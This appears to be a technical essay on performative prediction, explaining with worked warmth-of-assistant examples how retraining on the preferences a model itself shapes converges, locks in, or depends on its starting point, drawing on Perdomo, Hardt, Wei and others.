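- "This sentence is not true." If you guess that it is true, it follows that it isn't, and if you guess that it isn't, it follows that it is. The guess flips at every step.
- "This sentence is true." Either guess survives every revision, so the verdict depends on where you started.
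- Three sentences that refer to one another. The first is "The second or the third sentence is true", the second is "The first sentence is true", and the third is "The first sentence is not true". Whatever you guess, within three revisions you reach the verdict that the first two are true and the third is false, and it never changes again.

The same procedure works for a preference target. You guess which version will ship, work out what its users would come to want, make that the new guess, and repeat, doing this from every possible start. The target is *settled* if every start leads to the same answer, *start-dependent* if different starts settle on different answers, and *never settling* if the guesses keep changing from every start. The warmth example with w = 3 + 0.5h is settled. From any starting guess between 0 and 10, six revisions bring the guess within 0.1 of 6. The target is start-dependent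 if users come to want whichever of A and B they have, and never settling if they come to want whichever they lack.

This test can disagree with a simple count of the consistent answers. Suppose there are three versions, A, B and C. Users of A want A, users of B want C, and users of C want B. Only A satisfies its own users, so the circular definition has exactly one solution. But a guess that starts at B alternates between B and C and never reaches A. The 81% election forecast is similar. If the developer knows what each version's users want, it can choose A, and it would be odd to call the target ill defined. If it knows only how to train each version on what the last version's users want, and its current version is B, it won't reach A.

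Revision can also settle part of a target when the rest is unstable. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a paradoxical sentence joins the three above, and the original three still get fixed verdicts while the new one keeps flipping. Similarly, users might want a warm assistant whenever they have a cool one and a cool assistant whenever they have a warm one, but always want one that doesn't invent references. "The next version should not invent references" is then settled, even though how warm it should be isn't. A developer can act on the settled part without resolving the rest, as long as the two don't interact.

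Under Saul Kripke's well-known rival approach, paradoxical sentences are neither true nor false. According to the encyclopedia, most versions of this approach also treat all three interlinked sentences as neither true nor false, although people can work out which are true by ordinary reasoning. A developer that rejected every self-referring target as meaningless would make a similar mistake, because it would throw out targets that have an answer along with those that don't.

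Philosophers disagree about cases where the verdict depends on the starting guess. For Gupta and Belnap, the meaning of a circular concept is the revision rule itself, so if the rule allows two answers, there is no further fact about which is correct. Aladdin Yaqūb argued that a circular concept needs a starting guess before it can apply to anything, and that nothing outside the concept determines which guess to use. The obvious starting guess for a developer is the version people are using now. But if users come to want whichever version they have, the procedure will lead to A if the developer released A first and to B if it released B first, so the result shows only which version came first.

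## Stable points and best points of repeated retraining

A developer that trains each version on what users of the last one want is guessing what users of the new one will want, and revises that guess after each release. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this process settles on one version and how far that version can be from the best one.

They write θ for a version, described by one or more numbers, and D(θ) for the response map, which gives the data people produce while θ is in use. The loss of version θ on one piece of data z is ℓ(z; θ). The *performative risk* of a version is its average loss on the data it brings about itself:

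PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

In the warmth example, θ is the warmth h, the data are the wants w(h), and the performative risk is the long-run loss.

When a developer trains a new version, it tests candidates on data from the version in use. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also define a *decoupled* risk, which is the average loss of one version on the data another version produced. For the warmth example with w = 3 + 0.5h and loss (h − w)² + 2w, some of its values are:

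| Version in use | What its users want | Loss of 4 | Loss of 5 | Loss of 6 | Loss of 7 | Loss of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| 8 | 7 | 23 | 18 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

Training finds the version with the lowest loss in the current row, and deploying that version moves the developer to its row. In the row for version 8, the lowest loss is 14, for version 7, so the developer releases version 7. *Performative Prediction made practical*, a machine-learning conference tutorial published in ICLR Blogposts, uses a similar picture to explain retraining.

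Version 6 is a stable point because its own loss, 12, is the lowest in its row. Version 4 is the performative optimum because its own loss, 11, is lower than any other version's own loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can confirm that version 6 is stable by releasing it and looking at one row. To confirm that version 4 is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other version performs on its own users.

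### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem depends on three constants:

- The feedback strength b limits how far the data can move when the version changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues call it sensitivity and write it ε. They measure the difference between two sets of data by the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance you would have to shift the points of one set to turn it into the other.
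- The *strong convexity* γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. At a distance x from the minimum, the slope of the loss is at least γx.
- The *smoothness* β limits how fast that slope can change. It changes by at most β for each unit of change in the version, and by at most β for each unit of change in the data.

If b is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting version. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most bβ/γ.

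In the warmth example, the slope of the loss with respect to h is 2(h − w). It changes by 2 for each point of h or w, so γ and β are both 2, and the threshold for b is 1. With b = 0.5, each round halves the distance to the stable point, which is why the chain from version 8 went to 7, 6.5 and 6.25. The theorem also limits how long this takes. To get within a distance δ of the stable point from a starting distance d, the developer needs at most

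ln(d/δ) / (1 − bβ/γ)

rounds, rounded up. Getting from 8 to within 0.1 of 6 should therefore take at most six rounds, and in fact takes five.

The proof of the theorem compares two hypothetical worlds. The developer deploys version θ in one and version θ′ in the other, then retrains in both, which produces G(θ) and G(θ′).

1. G(θ′) minimises the loss in the second world, so the slope of that world's loss is zero there. (If the minimum is at the end of a scale, the proof uses an inequality instead.)
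2. The data in the two worlds differ by at most b times the distance between θ and θ′. At the same point G(θ′), the slope of the first world's loss is therefore at most βb times that distance.
3. The first world's loss has its minimum at G(θ). By strong convexity, its slope at G(θ′) is at least γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(θ′).

Steps 2 and 3 together give

|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (bβ/γ) |θ − θ′|

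If bβ/γ is below 1, retraining any two different versions brings them closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink distances, then guarantees that a stable point exists and that repeated retraining converges to it. There can't be a second stable point, because retraining would leave both where they are instead of bringing them closer.

The proof holds whichever way users respond to the new version, provided they don't respond too strongly. This makes it more useful to a developer than the 1954 argument, which showed that an answer exists but not how to reach it.

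### What happens past the threshold

Suppose users respond more strongly, with w = 3 + 1.2h. Retraining from a warmth of 8 gives 12.6, 18.12 and about 24.7, because each increase in warmth makes users want a larger one. The equation h = 3 + 1.2h still has a solution, −15, but retraining moves away from it, and a negative warmth may not mean anything. If b is 1, then w = 3 + h, and there is no stable point unless the scale ends somewhere.

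Retraining can also fail when the stable point is sensible. If users tire of warmth, so that w = 13.2 − 1.2h, version 6 satisfies its users. From version 8, though, retraining gives 3.6, then 8.88, then about 2.5. The developer could reach version 6 by moving only halfway to what users want in each round: from 8 to 5.8, then 6.02, then almost exactly 6. Smaller steps wouldn't help when w = 3 + 1.2h, because every step would still be in the wrong direction.

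For each condition of the theorem, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining fails without it. Strong convexity is the least obvious condition. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 10, and users of versions below 5 slightly prefer warmer answers while users of versions above 5 slightly prefer cooler ones. If their score for a candidate changes linearly with its warmth, training will go to one end of the scale, because the score doesn't penalise overshooting. The developer will then alternate between 0 and 10, however weak the preference is, even though a version at 5 would be stable.

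A developer could force convergence by adding a penalty for moving away from some fixed version, which makes the loss more sharply curved. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this can eliminate the equilibria worth finding. When w = 3 + 1.2h, adding a penalty of (h − 2)² to the loss makes training pick the midpoint between what users want and 2. Starting from version 8, training gives 7.3, 6.88 and 6.63, and eventually settles at 6.25. But users of version 6.25 want 10.5, so the versions stop changing only because the penalty offsets the pull toward what users want.

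### How far the stable point can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between any stable point and any performative optimum. It is at most

2Lb/γ

where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. If users hardly respond to the version, or the loss hardly depends on what they want, a developer that finds a stable point has almost found the best version too.

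The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the warmth example, with a scale from 0 to 10, what users want ranges from 3 to 8, and each one-point change in what they want can change the loss by up to 18. With b = 0.5 and γ = 2, the bound is 9, almost the whole scale, though the true distance between the versions at 6 and 4 is only 2. If b falls to 0.05, the bound falls to 0.6 and the true distance falls to about 0.06.

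Retraining misses the optimum because it ignores part of the effect of changing the version. An extra point of warmth changes the loss in two ways:

- With users' wants fixed, it changes the loss at a rate of 2(h − w).
- It also raises what users want by b, which changes the loss at a rate of b × (2(w − h) + 2).

At version 6 the first rate is 0, so retraining stops. The second rate is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a slightly cooler version would have a lower long-run loss. At version 4, where users want 5, the two rates are −2 and 2, which cancel. A developer that takes the second rate into account is choosing a version partly for its effect on what people want. A later section discusses whether training should do this.

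Ignoring the second rate can even lead to the worst version. In the earlier example from *Outside the Echo Chamber*, this happens when the feedback strength is between half the threshold and the threshold, where retraining still converges. The paper calls stability in such settings a "vacuous guarantee of performance".

A modified version of the warmth example shows this. Suppose users want w = 6 + 0.6(h − 6), and the developer thinks it is good for people to have definite tastes, whether for warmth or coolness. The developer's loss is (h − w)² − (w − 6)², which equals −0.2(h − 6)² once users have settled. If users' wants are held fixed, the loss is still lowest when h = w, so retraining goes from 8 to 7.2, 6.72 and on towards 6. But 6 has the highest long-run loss of any version. Each round improves the fit to what users want at the time but makes the long-run outcome worse by the developer's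 own standard.

### Why a stable point can be hard to find

When b is above the threshold, a cleverer method than retraining might still find a stable point, and it often can when there is only a single trait, such as warmth. If users of version 5 want more warmth, users of version 7 want less, and what users want changes smoothly between the two, then there is a stable point in between. The developer can get close enough to it by repeatedly halving the interval.

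Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable point is *PPAD-hard* when there are many traits, even if the loss is quadratic and the response map is linear, so there is probably no method that is always fast. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists but may take very long to find. Imagine an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. If you stand at the start of one path, it must end somewhere, but the end may be exponentially far away, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. If a problem is PPAD-hard, a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that no player would gain by changing alone. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

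Without limits on the traits, the developer can usually solve the linear equations directly. But if each trait has a scale with two ends, the developer also has to find out which traits finish at an end. With 50 traits that can each finish at the bottom, at the top or in between, there are about 7 × 10²³ combinations. A good method wouldn't try them all, but no known method always avoids an enormous search.

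If the developer wants high precision, the problem becomes hard just past the threshold. With each trait on a scale from 0 to 1 and an allowed error of 0.001 in the measure Anagnostides and colleagues use, bβ/γ is no more than about 1.07 in some hard cases. Fast methods still exist when the ratio is even closer to 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without assuming anything about PPAD, that a method that can only retrain and observe the result may need exponentially many rounds.

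These are worst cases, and real users may be much easier to satisfy. But the result rules out a general guarantee that a developer with enough computing power can find the self-consistent version.

### Mixtures of versions

The hardness result concerns a single stable version. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a developer can avoid it by choosing at random among several versions. A *stable mixture* is a set of versions, each with a probability of being chosen, such that no single version would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the data the mixture produced.

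The proof uses *no-regret learning*. Suppose a developer releases one version after another and records the data that follow each release. The developer's regret is the total loss of these versions minus the total loss that the best single version, chosen afterwards, would have had on the same data. With a no-regret method, regret grows more slowly than the number of releases, so the average regret per release shrinks towards zero. With a strongly convex loss, one such method is to retrain on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. Gradient descent, which adjusts the version a little after each observation, also works if its steps get smaller.

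No-regret methods keep regret low even against an opponent who sees each version and then picks the worst possible data, so they also keep it low when users respond in complicated ways. If a developer runs such a method for many rounds and then picks one of its past versions at random, the resulting mixture of versions is close to stable. This holds for any response map, even a discontinuous one.

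Farina and Perdomo cite evidence that such jumps occur in Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A student just below the cutoff is much more likely to graduate than one just above it.

In the earlier threshold example, users of versions with a warmth below 5 want 8, users of all other versions want 2, and the loss is the squared mismatch. Ordinary retraining alternates between 8 and 2 forever. If the developer instead sets each new version to the average of all the wants recorded so far, then starting from 8, the next versions are 2, 5, 4, 5, 4.4, 5 and about 4.6. The versions approach 5, with every other one at 5 and the rest getting closer to it from below.

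This mixture is almost stable. Half the recorded wants are 2 and half are 8, so no single version can have an average squared mismatch below 9, and the mixture's average is very close to 9. Version 5 is also the performative optimum in this case.

Some choices between versions have no stable mixture. In the earlier case where users of A want B and users of B want A, any mixture gives everyone the wrong version every time. On the same data, always choosing A would have been right whenever the developer released B, and vice versa, so at least one of these fixed choices would have been right half the time or more. No mixture is therefore stable. Farina and Perdomo's theorem doesn't apply because a convex loss requires a continuous range of versions, and there is nothing between A and B.

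### Whether users would recognise a stable mixture as what they wanted

A developer could adopt a stable mixture as its preference target by rotating versions over time or assigning them to users at random. Farina and Perdomo describe a stable solution as one whose predictions "look optimal in hindsight" on the data it shaped. The mixture in the threshold example fits this description, yet every user is three points away from what she wants. Someone with version 5 wants 2, and someone with a slightly cooler version wants 8. Both could agree that no single version would have fitted the recorded wants better and still not have what they wanted.

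The comparison also doesn't measure how users would have fared with another version, because it uses wants that other versions produced. On the recorded wants, version 2 fits half perfectly and misses the other half by 6 points, so its average loss is 18. But if the developer had released only version 2, every user would have wanted 8, and the loss would have been 36.

A user might reasonably accept the weaker claim that, given how people reacted, the developer had no reason to replace its policy with one fixed version. This gives some protection against a developer that keeps chasing the latest complaints. But it doesn't give any particular user a version she would choose, whereas a single self-consistent version would if all users responded alike. Such a version exists in the original warmth example, where a no-regret method leads towards version 6 and users would recognise the result as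 what they want.

### How many releases it takes

Theorems about data are usually stated in terms of the number of examples, but a developer may run out of chances to release a new model before it runs out of data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of a large platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

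Their earlier method needs a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed gap between the mixture's loss and the best single version's. The new one needs roughly

d × ln(1/ε)

deployments, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and the formula leaves out constants and smaller factors. Each deployment shows in which direction the loss falls on the resulting data, and this allows the algorithm to discard a large part of the remaining range, like halving an interval but in many dimensions. It then calculates how often to use each version it has tried. The paper also proves that when ε is small, no method can do much better in the worst case.

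For a gap of 0.01, the formula gives about 5 deployments for one trait and 230 for 50 traits. Meta deployed 15 versions of its character model in about 15 months. If d is the number of weights in a large language model rather than the number of traits, the formula gives billions of deployments. The result is useful only if the developer describes its versions by a few adjustable traits and keeps everything else fixed.

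Farina and Perdomo also show that a developer can do without the mixture if bβ/γ is at most 1. It can average the parameters of the versions in the mixture their algorithm finds, and the resulting single version is approximately stable. This works even at the threshold, and it avoids the slow progress of retraining just below it. Suppose w = 0.06 + 0.99h, which again makes version 6 stable. Retraining from version 8 takes 299 rounds to get within 0.1 of 6, whereas searching a scale from 0 to 10 by repeated halving takes six trials. Each trial would need a lot of data, though, because users of version 6.1 want only 0.001 points less than they have.

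### Errors that carry over between rounds

With limited data, the developer never knows exactly what users want, and each error affects the next round. If the developer overestimates how much warmth users want and releases a version that is slightly too warm, users come to want more warmth, and the next estimate will be too high even if the developer measures their new preference perfectly. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate confidence regions that account for these inherited errors, for each round of retraining and for the stable point.

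In the warmth example, let s² be the variance of the sampling error in one round. The total variance after the next round is

s² + b² × (total variance after this round)

and it settles at s²/(1 − b²). When b is 0.5, a developer that counts only the latest round's error will calculate 95% intervals that contain the true value about 91% of the time. When b is 0.9, they contain it only about 61% of the time. Collecting more data makes the intervals narrower but doesn't correct this, since the inherited errors shrink at the same rate as the new ones.

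To correct it, the developer has to estimate how much the data change with the deployed version. Gao and colleagues do this by deploying slightly altered versions and comparing the resulting data. They tested their method on synthetic data, a simulated school programme and a language-model system that generates its own training data. In all three, conventional confidence regions could miss the stable point much more often than they should.

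The language-model test trained only a *router*, rather than a whole model on its own output. The router determines which responses the system samples and therefore which data it learns from next. The method also assumes strong convexity and a smooth response, so it doesn't yet give a confidence region for the weights of a chat assistant.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

The loss of a large neural network isn't a convex function of its weights. It usually has many low points, and very different weights can produce the same answers, whereas strong convexity requires a single lowest point. Training also stops before reaching the exact minimum. The convergence theorem and the distance bound therefore aren't guaranteed to hold for these networks, and even the results on mixtures require a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a non-convex loss in which every mixture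 falls short of stability by at least a fixed amount.

Distance between weights is also a poor measure of feedback strength. Users respond to what a model writes, so a large change in the weights shouldn't affect them if the answers stay the same, while a small change might if it alters the answers. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) defines the response map on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, which is closer to how people experience a model. A developer can instead describe versions by traits such as warmth or length, for which a convex loss is more plausible. It then has to assume that training can change those traits without changing anything else users care about.

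People may also use assistants from several companies, all of which shape what they want. Farina and Perdomo report from earlier work that retraining converges for several developers at once if the squares of their bβ/γ ratios add up to less than 1. One developer with a ratio of 0.5 easily meets this condition, but four such developers do not, because their squares add up to exactly 1. No-regret methods still lead to a stable mixture in this case if every developer uses one.

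### Responses with memory

The basic framework also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, that people always react to a version as if it were the first one deployed. That assumption is wrong for someone who has just lost an assistant she used for a year.

In 2022, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced a version of the framework in which the data move only part of the way towards their settled state after each release. Suppose what users want moves half the remaining distance each month and the developer retrains monthly. In the original warmth example, a model with warmth 8 is then followed by models with warmth 7, 6.75 and 6.56 instead of 7, 6.5 and 6.25, so the developer approaches the same stable point more slowly.

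Memory can also make retraining settle when it otherwise wouldn't. If users tire of warmth and w = 12 − h, retraining without memory alternates between 8 and 4. With memory, users who move from version 8 to version 4 want 6 after a month, because their wants have moved only halfway from 4 to 8. The developer releases version 6, and they stay satisfied. But when w = 3 + 1.2h, memory only slows the growth. The release after version 8 is 12.6 with or without memory, and the one after that is 15.36 with memory instead of 18.12.

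Lee and Zrnic (2026) consider a different case, in which the model doesn't affect part of the data. If half the users in the runaway example always want 3, users want 3 + 0.6h on average, and retraining converges to 7.5. At that point the unaffected users still want 3 while the others want 12, a disagreement that the average doesn't show.

Both of these models assume that the effect of each version follows a fixed pattern. Farina and Perdomo instead let the data depend in any way on the whole history of releases. A no-regret method then produces a *stable sequence*, meaning that no fixed version would have had a lower average loss than the sequence on the data from all the rounds. The versions need not converge, and the comparison again ignores how people would have changed if the developer had released the fixed version from the start.

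If exposure permanently changes what people want, there may be no response map, because what users of a version want can also depend on which versions they used before. Suppose people always want the greatest warmth they have ever had. Users who have only had version 4 want 4, but users who move from version 8 to version 4 still want 8. A developer that always starts with version 8 will therefore never observe people who are satisfied with 4.

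## Why there can be several stable points, and what picks one

If users select the data the next version learns from, retraining can end at different points depending on where it starts, even when preferences are free to move in either direction. Wei and colleagues analyse this case.

### When the model and the preferences move together

Their model produces items, such as pictures or kinds of reply, and p(x) is item x's share of its output. A list of numbers w describes what users like, and a similar list describes each item's features. The reward r(x) measures how well the two lists match, on a scale from −1 to 1. In each round users see several items and keep one, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(τr), where τ measures how decisively they choose. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

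The developer then trains the next model on a mixture. A share η consists of items that users kept, and the rest is fixed *reference data*, such as real photographs. If users choose from a large number of items at a time, the update is

new p(x) = (1 − η) × (share of x in the reference data) + η × p(x) × e^(τr(x)) / A

where A is the average of e^(τr) over the current output. Preferences then move a fraction a of the way towards what the new model produces:

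new w = (1 − a) × w + a × (average features of the new output)

Once preferences stop moving, users want exactly the average of what they get, and nothing remains of what they wanted at the start.

Suppose an assistant writes warm and cool replies equally often, and users give warmth a weight of 0.6 and coolness 0.4, so warm replies lead by 0.2 in reward. With τ = 5, a = 0.1 and no reference data, selection multiplies the odds of a warm reply by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, which raises the share of warm replies from 50% to 73%. Users then see more warmth, so the lead grows to 0.23 and then 0.28, and the share rises to 89% and then 97%. If users had started with the weights reversed, cool replies would have taken over at the same speed.

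Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, any item can be the end state. If the model produces only x and users want only x, neither will change. A mixed output can persist only if users like all the surviving items equally, and in the example any lead, however small, ends that balance. They call the result "winner lock-in" and prove that it happens whenever the model and its users start close enough to an item.

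With τ at 5 and items that share no features, being "close enough" for the theorem to apply requires an item to already make up more than 87.5% of the output. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a small early advantage wins from every starting point, though such an advantage does win in the two-reply example.

The model's replies and its users' preferences can also start on opposite sides. Suppose 95% of replies are warm but users lean towards cool ones by 0.1. With a = 0.1, the warm share slips to 92% while users get used to warmth. By the third round they prefer it, and warm replies take over. If users adapt ten times more slowly, they prefer cool replies for long enough that warm ones fall below half in the eighth round, and cool replies take over. The speed at which users adapt therefore determines whether the end state follows their first preference or the model's first output.

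The starting distribution also determines the relative shares of items that users can't tell apart. If two items have identical features, selection never favours one over the other. For example, an assistant might have two styles of warm reply, one slightly more accurate than the other. If users can't perceive the difference, repeated selection won't make the more accurate style any more common relative to the other.

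### The image experiments

To test the theory, Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 images, a simulated user selected 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on those, along with real pictures in some runs. The simulated user was a formula applied to an image classifier's output.

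When the formula favoured airplanes and the mix had no real pictures, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it favoured cats, cats came to dominate the output. With 90% real pictures, evenly spread over the classes, the output stayed close to even from both starts. With half real pictures, airplanes settled at around 50% of the output.

These runs show selection more clearly than they show preferences changing. The main runs set a to 0.01, so after 20 rounds about 82% of the user's preference still came from the original. Airplanes took over because the simulated user had preferred them from the start. When Wei and colleagues raised a to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly, because the preference first drifted towards the mixed output and the selection became less sharp. The image runs also all began with roughly even output, so they don't cover the case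 where the model initially favors one kind of image and its users prefer the other.

Most settings had a single run. The exception is a test with a second image generator, where three runs put airplanes at between 58.3% and 59.0% after ten rounds. A small language model, GPT-2, locked into sports stories or science stories in the same way when it wrote news. But its output was uneven even after training on nothing except balanced reference data, so it followed the equations only loosely. The equations are also far too fast for the image generator. They would take airplanes from 10% to about 94% in one round. (Part of the reason may be that a first batch of 10,000 images contains only about 1,000 airplanes to select.)

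### How much reference data is enough

With enough reference data there is only one end state, and every start leads to it. Wei and colleagues prove this under the condition

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1

with L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). The constant L_p limits how much the selected items can change when the model's output changes, and L_w limits how much they can change when preferences do. If the condition holds, each round brings any two starting states closer together, as in the convergence theorem for ordinary retraining.

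The condition is extremely strict. The main experiments use τ = 5, which makes L_p + 2L_w about 10 billion, so the theorem allows only about one user-selected item in every ten billion. The run with 10% user-selected data far exceeds this limit. Even when users choose almost at random, the limit is never more than a sixth of the data.

The true limit can be much looser. In the two-reply example with evenly balanced reference data, every starting point leads to the even split as long as η is below 2/(2 + τ), which is about 29% for τ = 5. Near an even split, selection and adaptation together turn a one-point lead into a lead of 1 + τ/2 points, and the mixture keeps only a fraction η of that larger lead. The lead therefore shrinks away when η(1 + τ/2) is less than 1.

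Above the limit, reference data prevents collapse, but the starting point can still affect where the model ends up. With half the data from users, the example has two stable end states, one with about 73% warm replies and one with about 27%. With 90% from users, they are at about 95% and 5%. So a model can settle at a healthy-looking mix of outputs that still depends on where it began. For this reason, the run in which airplanes levelled off at around 50% could have had one possible end state or several. To show that there was only one, somebody would have to start from cats with the same mixture and get the same level of airplanes.

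### A part of the outcome that the model does not affect

A more optimistic result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. One of his examples is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is a sum:

outcome = m + b × (deployed prediction)

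Here m is a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of the video. He calls it the *stable signal*. The warmth example has the same form, with w = m + bh and m = 3.

The earlier theorem guarantees that retraining converges only if b is small enough, which in the warmth example means below 1. Hardt adds a penalty for large values, so that training minimises

(h′ − w)² + λh′²

where h′ is the new version's warmth and λ is a weight the developer chooses. Setting the slope to zero gives 2(h′ − w) + 2λh′ = 0, so h′ = w/(1 + λ). Since the users of the current version h want m + bh, one round of retraining is

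h′ = (m + bh) / (1 + λ)

At a fixed point h′ equals h, which gives h(1 + λ) = m + bh and therefore

h = m / (1 + λ − b)

Each round multiplies the distance to this point by b/(1 + λ), so retraining converges from every start when |b| < 1 + λ. A large enough penalty achieves this for any b. Engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data, but here the penalty damps the feedback.

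The result also holds if the model changes which questions people ask, as long as they still ask every kind. If people asked for recipes more or less often, the amount of data about recipes would change, but the best answer to each request would stay the same.

In the earlier runaway case, w = 3 + 1.2h, setting λ = 1 means each round gives 1.5 + 0.6h. The versions go from 8 to 6.3, 5.28 and 4.67, and settle at 3.75. As with the earlier penalty, users would not choose the version they end up with, since they want 7.5.

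### Estimating b from two retrainings

A developer can also use these numbers to find out how strongly its model influences its users. Successive changes in warmth shrink by the factor b/(1 + λ). In the example, the first retraining changes the warmth by −1.7 and the second by −1.02. The ratio is 0.6, and multiplying it by 1 + λ = 2 gives b = 1.2. The model-independent part follows from the same three versions:

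m = 2 × (6.3 − 0.6 × 8) = 3

The developer can stop retraining after two rounds and calculate where it would have converged, or what would have happened with a different penalty.

The estimate is fragile because it is calculated as if the model caused every change in what users want. Suppose m rises from 3 to 3.3 between the two retrainings, perhaps because a rival's warmer assistant becomes popular. The third version then has a warmth of 5.43 instead of 5.28. The same calculation gives b = 1.02 and m = 4.4, so the developer would underestimate its own influence and think that users had wanted much more warmth all along. Hardt notes that the method stops working when m or b varies over time, unless the developer knows something about how they vary. Sampling error also distorts the estimate, especially near the fixed point, where the changes are small.

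### The ranking survives but the level does not

Hardt's claim is about rankings. Suppose m is 3 for recipes and 4 for condolence letters, and b is 1.2 for both. The fixed points then depend on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty weight λ | Warmth of recipes | Warmth of condolence letters | Warmth that users come to want in recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 8 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 4 | 6.6 |
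| 2 | 1.67 | 2.22 | 5 |

Condolence letters are always a third warmer than recipes, so retraining recovers their order and ratio. But the developer sets the level of warmth through λ and can make it almost anything. A penalty weight equal to b gives exactly m, the unexposed target from earlier, though the data don't show that this is the right penalty.

If a developer needs only the ranking, it can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the stable signal for any positive b, unless retraining starts from the exact opposite of the signal. He gives the example of clicks that are 90% due to a platform's own display ranking and 10% due to quality, and concludes that repeated training will eventually settle on quality. In this case, his bound on the error falls by 10% a round, so the bound takes 22 rounds to fall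 to a tenth of its starting value.

The ranking is preserved only if b is the same for every topic. Suppose users' taste in condolence letters hardly depends on the assistant, with b = 0.2. With λ = 1, the letters settle at 4/1.8, or about 2.2, while recipes stay at 3.75. Recipes are now warmer, although people left to themselves would want warmer letters. Topics where users are easily influenced move up the ranking for that reason alone. Even when b is the same for both topics, the order reverses if b is above 1 and the developer uses its estimate of b to calculate the stable points without a penalty. With b = 1.2, it gets −15 for recipes and −20 for the letters.

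### Whether preferences have a stable part

Hardt's whole argument depends on m being nonzero. If people had no taste for warmth apart from the taste the assistant gave them, the penalised version would shrink to zero, and the rescaled version would keep whatever ranking it started with.

For some traits, a stable part seems very likely. Someone who asks for help with a tax form wants the figures to be right whichever assistant she is used to, because the tax office will check them. The outside world constrains preferences much less for tone, length or how often an assistant pays compliments. The preference rule that Wei and colleagues use has no stable part at all, since every round replaces a little of the old preference with the model's output. The next section takes up the empirical question of how closely real users resemble either picture.

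Even if part of users' taste never changes, that may not prevent lock-in. In the earlier example of warm and cool replies, with τ = 5 and no reference data, suppose half of users' taste is fixed and favours cool replies by 0.2, while the other half adapts to the replies they see. Once nearly all replies are warm, the adapted half favours warmth by almost 1. Overall, users then favour warmth by about 0.4 and keep selecting warm replies. The fixed part would have to make up more than five-sixths of their taste to break the lock-in.

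This differs from Hardt's result because selection is a nonlinear response. When users pick favourites from a batch, a lead multiplies the odds every round, whereas in Hardt's model a lead in one round adds a proportional amount to the next.

Hardt considers a language model that trains on a mixture of real text and unfiltered text from its predecessor. If a share η of the mixture is generated, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the real text by η. Even with 90% generated text, the gap shrinks by 10% a round, so the model approaches the real text from any starting point. In the two-reply example, by contrast, 90% user-selected data left two end states far apart. The starting point matters there because users select the data, not because the model trains on its own output.

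(If the developer keeps all old data in the pool instead of replacing it, the gap still closes, but more slowly. With equal amounts of real and generated text added each round, it takes roughly a hundred times as many rounds to make the gap ten times smaller.)

### When the developer and the public both select

In the cases so far, only users select the data. In practice the developer also filters outputs, and may disagree with users. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which an "Owner" selects outputs to train the next model on, and a "Public" then keeps some of what that model produces by sharing or upvoting it. Both choose by the same kind of formula as before, but their preferences never change. The original human data shrinks toward zero as a share of the total.

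The outcome depends on whether the two have any favourites in common:

- If they do, only the shared favourites survive. Anything that just one side ranks top disappears exponentially fast.
- If they don't, the Owner's favourites survive, and among those, the ones that the Public dislikes least.

In both cases the survivors keep the proportions they had in the first model.

Falahati and colleagues then prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no outcome of the loop can have all of these properties:

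- *Diversity*: outputs that only the Owner ranks top and outputs that only the Public ranks top both keep some lasting share.
- *Symmetric influence*: exchanging the Owner's preferences with the Public's would leave the outcome unchanged.
- *Independence from the start*: any two initial models that can produce everything lead to the same outcome.

If selection favours one output over another even slightly, the weaker one's share shrinks by some factor every round and goes to zero. Two outputs can both last only if selection treats them equally. Selection then never changes their relative shares, so the first model determines them. There is therefore a trade-off between keeping outputs diverse and making the result independent of the first model. The symmetry between the Owner and the Public fails when they share no favourites, because the Owner's favourites survive and the Public's don't.

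In the loop that Falahati and colleagues analyse, diversity fails in every case of disagreement, and giving up symmetry or accepting dependence on the start would not restore it. Designers therefore have less choice than the researchers imply when they conclude that designers must decide which of the properties to give up.

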